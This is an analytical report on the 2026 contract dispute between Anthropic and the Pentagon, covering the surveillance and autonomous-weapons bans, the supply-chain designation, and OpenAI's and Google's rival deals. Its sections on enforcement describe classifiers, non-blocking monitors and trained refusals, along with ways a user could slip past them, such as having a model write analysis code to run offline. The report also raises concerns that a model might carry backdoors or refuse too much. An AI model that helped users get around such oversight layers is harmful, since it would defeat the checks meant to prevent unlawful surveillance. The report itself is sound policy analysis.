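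The statement combined two of the answers a company in this position can give. Anthropic's "strong preference" was to keep serving the Pentagon with both bans in place. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with the move and keep its models available until it was complete. But Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the clause.

The same day, Pentagon spokesman Parnell repeated the threat of a designation and set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. on Friday. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with a God complex.

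### Penalties and negotiations at the same time

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the changeover.

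A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive of his own on X. He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Hegseth also wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and that the decision was final. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

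Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, under both Section 3252 and the 2018 supply-chain act. The appeals court in Washington, which later upheld the determination under the 2018 act, gave much the same chronology in its opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

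Michael and Amodei were still exchanging drafts. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael wrote that he had reviewed Amodei's latest version with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he added. He apparently attached new contract language, and said he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Later that day Anthropic received the letter saying the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

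There are at least two ways to read that email. Michael may have been trying to reach an agreement that would let Hegseth withdraw the penalties before they took effect. Judge Rita Lin, who decided Anthropic's case in the district court, found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. On either reading, Michael, who was Anthropic's chief counterpart, believed the two sides could agree on the wording.

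### The words still in dispute

The best evidence about the final disagreement is an internal memo that Amodei wrote on February 27 and that leaked to the press on March 4. He told his staff that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026) quotes him as saying that this line "exactly matched" the scenario that worried Anthropic most, and that the company found the request "very suspicious".

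The phrase mattered because of the gap in the law. If the contract banned mass surveillance of Americans but didn't mention bulk data, an agency could buy the location histories of two million people from a data broker and have Claude work out who attended which political meetings. It could then argue that this was lawful analysis of commercial records, not surveillance. Including the phrase would make that argument much harder.

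The Pentagon could have had an innocent reason to want the ban on analysing bulk data removed. Intelligence agencies routinely work with very large datasets, most of them presumably about foreigners, and a badly drafted ban could rule out ordinary work. A narrower clause might have covered only data about Americans. Whether either side proposed one isn't clear from Amodei's account or from Lin's ruling.

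Amodei's account also needs some caution because he wrote the memo in anger, a few hours after the directives. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), his statement of March 5, he apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date. It can't show what divided the two sides on March 4, after several more days of drafting. Lin mentioned the language that Michael attached that morning but did not quote it, so her ruling doesn't show how close "very close" was. Still, the memo and the email together suggest that the two sides disagreed over only a few lines, and that the weapons ban may no longer have been the main obstacle.

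### The Pentagon's account

Michael's memorandum gives the Pentagon's explanation of the failure. He wrote that, during the talks, Anthropic had gone from being a party to a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to being an unacceptable threat to national security. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for an approval role in operational decisions. In the last weeks, he said, it had used the negotiations for publicity and become hostile in the press. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, which he said the existing contract clearly permitted.

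These complaints reflect a serious worry that a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask what a supplier meant by "autonomous" or "surveillance". The official who spoke to Axios said there was considerable grey area around both bans, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. He added that the department has to obey US law regardless of Anthropic's usage policy.

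The claim about an approval role rests on one conversation. In a sworn statement of March 24, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them "in real time" to get permission for an exception to a red line. Reporters were probably describing the same conversation when they wrote about a hypothetical attack on the United States. According to Albergotti, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the country and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called that "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract language had allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated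 the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also found that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts".

Nobody has produced a recording, but the drafts could confirm or refute Anthropic's claim about the contract language. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The two accounts may also be closer than they sound. If a contract bans a category of use and the supplier offers to consider exceptions, the supplier may think it is being flexible, while the customer hears that it needs permission. Writing an exception for missile defence into the contract in advance avoids the telephone call to ask for permission, and Amodei confirmed at the February meeting that Claude could automate missile defence. But such an exception requires distinguishing defensive from offensive weapons, which Michael had refused to do.

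The complaint about operations concerns the US raid in January that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a defence software company, and somebody at Anthropic then asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior official told Axios that the question was asked in a way that suggested Anthropic might disapprove, because people had been shot in the raid. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed such matters with industry partners only in routine technical conversations. Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026) that the episode made defence leaders realise how much they depended on Anthropic and what they might lose if it cut them off.

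The court record doesn't show what the Anthropic executive asked, or whether the concern was technical, legal or moral. Michael didn't identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the government accepts that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any penalties, that the company had no objection to it. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, and better evidence that a customer that depends on a supplier may take even a question as a warning.

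The complaint about publicity is true, but it applies to both sides. While Amodei was giving interviews, administration officials were describing the talks to reporters and threatening to end the partnership. According to Lin, the private negotiations stayed respectful, and nobody in them suggested that Anthropic was untrustworthy until the dispute had become public. The leaked memo, in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies", was far more hostile than anything he had said openly. But the press published it on March 4, so it can't have been a reason for the decision Hegseth signed on March 3. It may have made a settlement harder afterwards.

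### Anthropic's account

Anthropic blames the failure on a demand that it give up two limits the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year. It says it made concessions on nearly everything else, was honest with the Pentagon about what its product couldn't do, and left military decisions to the military. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as he knew, the two limits had never held up the military's use of Claude. The limits covered what he called "high-level usage areas" and gave Anthropic no part in choosing targets or timing.

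The technical facts support much of this, because Anthropic had no control over a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If a commander had broken the usage policy during an operation, Claude would have kept working. Anthropic could only have responded afterwards, by complaining, suing or refusing to supply the next model.

Anthropic's account has weak points too. The bans had caused no trouble so far, but that is weak evidence of how they would work in a war, or on a platform open to many more users. One could answer its argument about reliability by pointing out that armed forces routinely decide for themselves whether a weapon is ready, and the Pentagon already tests each Claude model before deploying it. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but it certainly knows less about weapons. The joint research that Amodei offered might have combined their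 knowledge, so the Pentagon's failure to take up the offer somewhat weakens its claim that the bans were the obstacle.

### Why a narrow offer still failed

The precedent seems to have mattered more to the Pentagon than the two banned uses. An official insisted to Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with" surveillance or autonomous weapons, so dropping more restrictions was unlikely to help. Anthropic also failed to give officials a way to accept its terms without appearing to surrender. After January 9, any exception would have looked like a defeat for Hegseth's policy. Amodei faced the same problem with the Pentagon's preferred wording once he had declared his red lines in public. The two sides' drafts seem to have been closest in private emails, where neither man had an audience.

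Claude was hard to replace, which ought to have helped Anthropic. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company because "we need them and we need them now." Another conceded that the other developers were "just behind" in specialised government work. It was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and officials were speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

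In the simple model of a conditional offer, a high switching cost gives the supplier bargaining power. Here it also gave the customer a reason to leave, because after the Venezuela inquiry, the more officials relied on Anthropic, the more reason they had to want it out. Anthropic then gave up much of its remaining leverage by promising to keep its models available until a replacement was ready. This removed the worst consequence of rejecting its offer and made the penalties easier to impose. The president and Hegseth both ordered a six-month phase-out that depended on that kind of help. The promise was still responsible, since soldiers were using Claude in live operations and breaking off the service would have confirmed the Pentagon's fears.

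Neither side had a good way to detect a breach. It isn't obvious how much surveillance counts as "mass surveillance", and Anthropic could learn of a breach only from a leak, from a partner or by asking directly, which the Venezuela episode shows could go badly. A rule about analysing bulk data would have been easier to check, at least for an auditor with access to the system, because it described an activity rather than a purpose. According to Amodei, the Pentagon wanted to delete the phrase about bulk data.

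Anthropic's concessions didn't end the threat either. It had agreed to drop most of its restrictions before Hegseth first mentioned a designation, and the penalties took effect while the drafts were converging. Even full acceptance might not have been enough. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to suit its own moral views whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that the company couldn't have avoided the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. Lin's reading may be too strong, since the lawyers were defending the decision months after it was made, and Hegseth's ultimatum plainly implied that acceptance would be enough. But Anthropic had no firm assurance of that in February, and the Pentagon had only Amodei's word that there would never be a third exception.

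## What conditions can an agreement contain, and who can check them?

Anthropic and the Pentagon spent three months arguing over the wording of two bans, but Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon followed them. Besides wording, a condition needs someone to notice when the government breaks it and some consequence when that happens.

### Conditions written into the contract

The simplest condition bans the customer from using the model for a named purpose. If the customer does so anyway, usually only the officials involved, their lawyers and perhaps the contractor that runs the platform would know. The developer may not have a direct contract covering that use. Claude ran on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir. Tillipman explained in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the limits on such a model may be in a separate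 commercial agreement between the developer and the platform company.

The remedies are weak as well. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor that believes the government has broken a contract typically has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible type of contract that falls outside the main procurement rules and gives the parties only the remedies they negotiated.

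A contract can instead refer to existing law, so that the government agrees to use the model only as certain statutes, orders and policies allow. The government has to obey those laws anyway, so the reference mainly lets the company treat an unlawful use as a breach of contract. The company would first have to show that the use was unlawful, a question the government's own lawyers usually answer first, sometimes in secret. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a law about business records. He also cites legal memos from 2001, later revoked, that claimed dragnet surveillance and torture were lawful.

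A ban can also allow case-by-case exceptions. The customer has to ask, so the company learns of a sensitive use before it happens, without needing to see any prompts. Officials may see this as a veto, as the quarrel over missile defence showed, unless the contract lists the exceptions in advance. The parties can also require a new contract for a whole class of users. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need one before using its models.

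Finally, the company can reserve the right to terminate the contract. Tillipman noted that this does nothing about a forbidden use while the contract is in force, and the harm may be done by the time the company acts. Termination also takes the model away from everyone, including users who kept to the terms. A company that terminates and then loses in court could owe damages, so it will hesitate if the wording is ambiguous. The government might also not let it leave. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

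### Conditions built into the technology

Cloud-only deployment means that the model stays on servers in a data centre and users send requests to it over a network. The customer can't install a copy on an edge device, such as the computer inside a drone, so it is hard to build the model into a weapon that has to work without a connection. But cloud-only deployment doesn't control how the answers are used, and the model can still produce a list of targets for drones that don't run it. It also doesn't guarantee that the developer can monitor use. Outside cloud providers helped to deliver Claude Gov, for example, and Anthropic couldn't see any of the prompts.

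A safety stack that the company runs itself can detect a breach as it happens and stop it. But forbidden requests are probably rare, so even an accurate classifier could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military network sends a model a million requests a day and 100 of them break the agreement. A classifier that catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones would raise about 1,090 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. If it blocked every request it flagged, it would block about eleven legitimate requests for each breach it stopped. If it only raised alarms, someone would have to read more than a thousand requests a day.

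On a classified network, that person needs a security clearance. Cleared company staff can look into an alarm, ask what a project is for and hear about uses that no filter would recognise. But they may be unable to tell the public, or even colleagues without clearances, what they have seen, and they depend on the customer's goodwill to do their jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman.

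Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even on a closed, unmonitored network, and the company doesn't need to detect a breach because the model refuses the request. But the customer can look for refusals during testing and reject a model that refuses too much. The model also has little information beyond the prompt. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, called technology "a crude instrument" for controlling behaviour because it misses context, and cited the refusals that had obstructed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

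The Pentagon has objected to technical limits as well as contractual ones. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thought officials could reasonably read this as also covering filters and refusals. The General Services Administration has since drafted a similar rule for civilian agencies. It would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own discretionary policies.

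### Two designs

Anthropic relied mostly on contract terms for its Pentagon work. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. It accepted looser terms and says it relies on several technical layers. The left column below follows the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the right column follows OpenAI's own description in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

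| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in the usage policy, which bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing law |
| Deployment | Through partner companies' platforms | Cloud only, with no copies on edge devices |
| Filters | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
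| What the company can see | Neither the prompts nor the scores | Enough to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines |
| Company staff | Answer the Pentagon's questions during testing | Cleared engineers on site, with safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Changing the system | Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests | OpenAI can change the filters around the model |

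The court made its findings in a dispute about sabotage. Michael's memorandum had warned that Claude could contain hidden backdoors, or "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. The court found nothing in the administrative record to explain how either could happen. A deployed Claude model is static, so it can't degrade or change by itself. Before each new version goes into use, testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

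Anthropic could therefore hardly examine how the Pentagon used its product, although the Pentagon could examine the product itself quite thoroughly. All four AI companies with 2025 agreements could receive briefings on military missions, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Such a briefing might give a company a general picture, but the Pentagon chooses what to include.

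OpenAI criticised this arrangement without naming Anthropic, saying that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That was a largely fair description of Claude Gov. OpenAI also claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment. Whether that is true depends on the contract's wording and on how the technical layers work in practice.

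### What OpenAI's clauses cover

The clauses OpenAI published are narrower than the three red lines it announced: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because of the word "independently", the clause doesn't cover a model that recommends targets to a person who then approves them. It also applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes Department policy itself.

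The same passage cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, but only for the requirement that the military test such systems realistically before deployment. A weapon that passed the tests would meet that requirement. The clause on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited, covering only decisions that already require a human's approval.

OpenAI answers that it relies on cloud-only deployment as well as the contract. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which cloud-only deployment rules out. This is a serious answer in the case of a drone that has lost its connection, but it is less convincing for weapons that stay connected, or for a system in which software on the weapon carries out a plan that the cloud model produced.

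The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", in line with existing law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. An official could argue that any monitoring with a written purpose and a lawyer's approval is constrained, and that records anyone can buy aren't private.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment. Altman said that the company had been trying to calm the situation but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The new language has two parts:

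- "Consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to carry out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".
- The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The revised clause was an improvement because it names purchased data, which the first version didn't mention, and no longer depends on whether the information is private. It also covers surveillance of a single American, so on its face it is broader than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. Three days earlier, according to Amodei, the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to delete a phrase about the analysis of "bulk acquired data". The Pentagon was apparently willing to mention such data if the clause prohibited deliberate tracking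 but did not restrict other analysis.

Several qualifiers could still undo much of the promise. "Consistent with applicable laws" might mean that the ban adds to existing law, or that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thought that the agreement's structure favoured the narrower reading and left the Pentagon to interpret it. EFF objected that the government has long taken a lax view of what the law allows and has fought to keep courts from ruling on it.

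The word "intentionally" excludes what intelligence lawyers call incidental collection, in which an agency targets foreigners but also collects Americans' data. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word was "the get out of jail free card right there". Laperruque cited US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

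Even the meaning of "surveillance" is uncertain. Laperruque wrote that the government has long applied the word only to collecting data, not to searching data it already holds. The amendment's reference to the "use" of purchased information suggests a broader meaning, but OpenAI has published no definitions. In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents but generally not people on temporary visas.

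### Is the law frozen?

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes in law or policy wouldn't loosen the limits. If so, the agreement is much stronger than an ordinary "any lawful use" clause, because the Pentagon couldn't give itself more freedom by rewriting a directive.

The published clauses don't clearly have that effect. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The other references don't specify a version. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. Phrases such as "applicable law" and "Department policy" would normally mean the law and policy in force when the Pentagon uses the system. Another clause could settle the point, but Tillipman observed that outsiders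 can't judge how the freeze works without the full agreement.

Freezing the text also wouldn't stop its interpretation from changing. If government lawyers decided next year that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, permitted a new kind of analysis, they could say it always had.

### "Safety theater"

Amodei's leaked memo of February 27 contained the harshest criticism of OpenAI's approach. According to The Decoder, he wrote that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He gave no calculation for these percentages, and he was attacking a rival.

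His technical argument was that a model's input doesn't indicate whether a human is involved. A request to rank 40 vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or a program will pass it straight to a missile battery. A filter has the same problem with surveillance, because a table of coordinates doesn't show who bought it or why.

OpenAI replies that it relies on several layers at once. A classifier may catch uses that a cleared engineer never sees, and the engineer may know facts that aren't available to the classifier. This is reasonable in principle, and even a filter that is "20% real" could do more than the monitor on Claude Gov. But OpenAI has published no figures on how often its filters catch forbidden military uses, so outsiders can't tell how far the charge is justified.

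It is also unclear what happens when the layers conflict with the contract. If a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, OpenAI can invoke its "full discretion" over the safety stack and the Pentagon can invoke "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asked which provision would prevail. Altman told his staff he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that he expected the models' quality to do at least as much as the contract to keep the filters in place.

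### What has changed since March

The latest wording on OpenAI's page is from March 2. The parties had not formally signed it as of March 3, according to Axios sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but didn't quote the clauses.

That month The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government employees, including at combatant commands, which direct military operations. In the unredacted text, the engineers' task is to help the military install and use the system. The government redacted all of a section headed "System Oversight," which might give the engineers or OpenAI some power to check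 how the system is used. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that such close collaboration cast doubt on the limits the companies said they had set.

In another document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that both sides signed a paper on February 6 that appeared to accept the version containing this request. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract omitted it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. It is unclear from this evidence who is right, but the request shows that the Pentagon wanted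 fewer refusals.

The ban on use by intelligence agencies is also hard to confirm. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it, but neither part of the published amendment mentions it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract, though he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he isn't neutral. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time of the March statement. Cyber Command has shared a leader with the National Security Agency (NSA), the largest of the agencies that OpenAI says it excluded, so the exclusion may be less clear-cut than the announcement implied.

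Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told The Atlantic that the public had to choose "between trusting OpenAI or not" (article reproduced by the AI Incident Database). The Decoder reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the amendment, wrote that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies.

### Purchased location data under both sets of terms

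Suppose the army is preparing to send troops to an American city. A planning office buys six months of location records for 500,000 phones from a data broker. The office wants a model to list the phones that were at three protests and work out where each one is kept overnight, which in most cases will identify the owner.

The law on this is unsettled. The Internet Governance Project wrote that current law allows the government to buy such data and analyse it with AI. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this", according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Her colleague Boaz Barak said that the Pentagon hadn't asked for such analysis and that the agreement didn't permit it. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for some electronic location tracking. But Laperruque noted that the government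 has never published its legal argument for buying the data instead, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. A contract that permits whatever is lawful therefore leaves it unclear whether the government may do this.

The office would probably be breaking the ban on mass surveillance in Anthropic's terms. If the contract also mentioned the analysis of bulk data, the breach would be hard to dispute. But nothing would stop the office unless the model refused, and Anthropic would learn of the project only if somebody told the company.

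OpenAI's original terms were much weaker on this point. The office could say that purchased records weren't private and that a written plan constrained the monitoring. One phrase might have hindered the office because it tied intelligence activities to rules requiring a foreign intelligence purpose, but the office could reply that protecting troops isn't an intelligence activity.

The amended terms appear to forbid the project, because the office is deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. To defend the project, the office would have to argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" permits whatever the law permits.

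The office could instead ask the model to search the same 500,000 records for phones belonging to foreign agents. The model would have to process the movements of every American in them, but the office could say it intended to track only foreigners. OpenAI's amendment probably allows this search, while a flat ban on analysing bulk data about Americans would not. That may be why the Pentagon disliked such a ban.

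OpenAI would have a better chance of noticing either request. A classifier might recognise half a million sets of coordinates in an American city, and a cleared engineer might hear about the project. But the office could avoid the classifier by asking the model to write a program that finds where a phone is at night. The office could then run the program on its own computers, and the location data would never reach OpenAI's filters.

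Anthropic's terms would therefore give it a stronger case once the facts were known. OpenAI's system, if it works as OpenAI describes, makes the company more likely to learn those facts. A better agreement would combine a specific rule about bulk data with a way to check how officials use the model.

### How narrow a red line can be

On February 28, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part, he said he didn't know. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said the use in question wouldn't have broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

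No public evidence shows that Claude helped select the school. But his answer shows how little a company can know about how its model was used, even after a disaster publicized worldwide. It also shows how much Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare leaves out. A model could propose a target, rank it and describe it wrongly without violating the ban, as long as a person approved the strike.

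That approval may not mean much. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon used a platform that runs Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But Laperruque warned of systems where the human is "in loop in name only". He cited the Israeli military's Lavender system, whose users sometimes spent less than a minute on a target the software had generated.

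Anthropic kept its restriction narrow on purpose because it wanted to support most military work. As a result, people who hear "no autonomous weapons" may assume the company has ruled out far more than it has. OpenAI's clause would probably have allowed the same use, because it includes the word "independently".

### Enforcement and the fear of interference

Michael's memorandum said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic couldn't do that to a deployed model. OpenAI's system, as the company describes it, comes much closer to what Michael feared, because OpenAI can update its classifiers at any time and a cloud service is easier to cut off than a copy on the customer's own network.

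The Pentagon accepted that system anyway. Tillipman attributes this to OpenAI leaving the interpretation of its limits to the government, so the agreement didn't look like a constraint and removed the risk that a supplier would switch off its model during an operation. This explains why the Pentagon accepted the contract language better than why it accepted the filters, which could still block a lawful request by mistake. The blacked-out oversight section may restrict how OpenAI can use the filters, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more.

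A company that wants to enforce its conditions has to consider how the government sees its enforcement tools. A filter that can block illegal surveillance can also block a lawful search for a missile launcher by mistake, and people could die as a result. The government worried even about Anthropic's limited power to train the next model, and an appeals court later accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk.

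The two sides could reduce the problem by monitoring for breaches without interrupting the system. The monitor on Claude Gov already recorded risk scores without blocking anything. If an independent auditor with a security clearance could read those scores, examine the worst cases and tell both parties whether a breach had occurred, the company would find out about breaches and commanders wouldn't have to fear a sudden refusal. But the auditor would find most breaches only after they had happened. To prevent them, the company would need the power to interrupt the system, which is the power a military customer has most reason to refuse.

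## Can companies hold the same conditions when rivals accept fewer?

A company that wants an outside auditor and a specific rule on bulk data asks for much more than a rival that will settle for "all lawful uses". If both have good models, the government can buy from the rival. Whether a company can keep its conditions therefore depends partly on the terms its competitors accept.

### What a common line would be worth

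In the simple model of a conditional offer, the state valued a company's AI system at 100. The company's conditions reduced that value by 2 for excluded uses and 5 for the precedent they set, leaving 93. A rival's unrestricted system was worth 98, or 94 after subtracting 4 for the difficulty of switching, so the state switched to the rival.

If every leading supplier insists on the same conditions, the state can still turn to a weaker developer or to a model that anyone can download, but the best of these is worth only 80. Switching then brings the state 76, while accepting the conditions brings 93, so it accepts. It would accept even if it put the harm from the precedent at 20 instead of 5, because accepting would still bring 78. This matters because the Pentagon seems to have objected more to the precedent than to losing the two banned uses.

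Only the companies whose models could replace one another need to hold the same conditions. In February 2026 xAI was willing to sign without conditions, but defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might have held shared conditions without xAI. Just Security urged roughly this at the time, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models gave the companies leverage only if they used it together.

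Punishing the companies would also hurt the government more if they all held the same conditions. The Pentagon could blacklist one supplier and buy from the others, but blacklisting three would have left the military with second-best models. An order under the Defense Production Act could still work against all three, since it compels a company to supply instead of excluding it.

### Why suppliers break ranks

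In this model, two suppliers each decide whether to keep their conditions or sign without them. The values below come from the earlier model, where K is the credibility a company loses by complying. The only addition is that a supplier that signs while its rival holds out also gains the rival's work, worth another 6.

| | The rival keeps its conditions | The rival signs without them |
|---|---|---|
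| The company keeps its conditions | 8 | −6 |
| The company signs without them | 16 − K | 10 − K |

If K is 6, a company that signs gets 10 if its rival keeps the conditions and 4 if the rival also signs. A company that keeps the conditions gets 8 if its rival does too and −6 if the rival signs. Each company does better by signing whatever the other does, so both sign and get 4, when they could have had 8 by keeping the conditions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an informal agreement between the two won't solve it, because each gains by breaking it.

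If K is 10 and the rival holds out, signing is worth only 6, less than the 8 from holding out too. If the rival signs, signing is worth 0, which is better than the −6 from holding out alone. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both would hold out if each were sure the other would.

With these numbers, a supplier with K below 2 prefers to sign even if all the others would refuse. Suppliers with K between 2 and 8 face a prisoner's dilemma, and those between 8 and 16 face an assurance game. A supplier with K above 16 will refuse even if all the others sign.

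Even if each rival is likely to hold firm, a company may not be confident enough that all of them will. A company with K = 10 should keep its conditions only if the chance that the common line holds is above 75%. Suppose it has three rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold firm, and the common line holds only if all three do. The chance of that is about 73%, so the company signs, although all four might have preferred the common line. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a real case that looks similar. In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

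The state can make assurance even harder by punishing whoever holds out. If a lone holdout loses 20 instead of 6, a company with K = 14 needs to be 73% sure that its rival will also hold out, up from 25%. Officials seem to have understood this. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that one official acknowledged the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other three laboratories.

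K also falls as more companies sign, because a late signer can say that everyone else has done it. Suppose a company would lose 17 by signing first but only 12 once two rivals have signed, and that refusing is worth −6 either way. It would refuse to sign first, because signing would be worth −7, but it would sign after the two rivals, when signing would be worth −2. A government that wants no conditions should therefore start with the supplier that would lose least by signing.

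### What the other suppliers signed

xAI came first. On February 23, 2026, a defence official confirmed that the company, now part of SpaceX, had agreed to put Grok on classified systems for "all lawful use", as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. OpenAI followed on February 27 with an agreement for "all lawful purposes", whose limits mostly refer to existing law.

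Google signed its contract with the Pentagon on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, and that the system "is not intended for" either purpose. This wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, according to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

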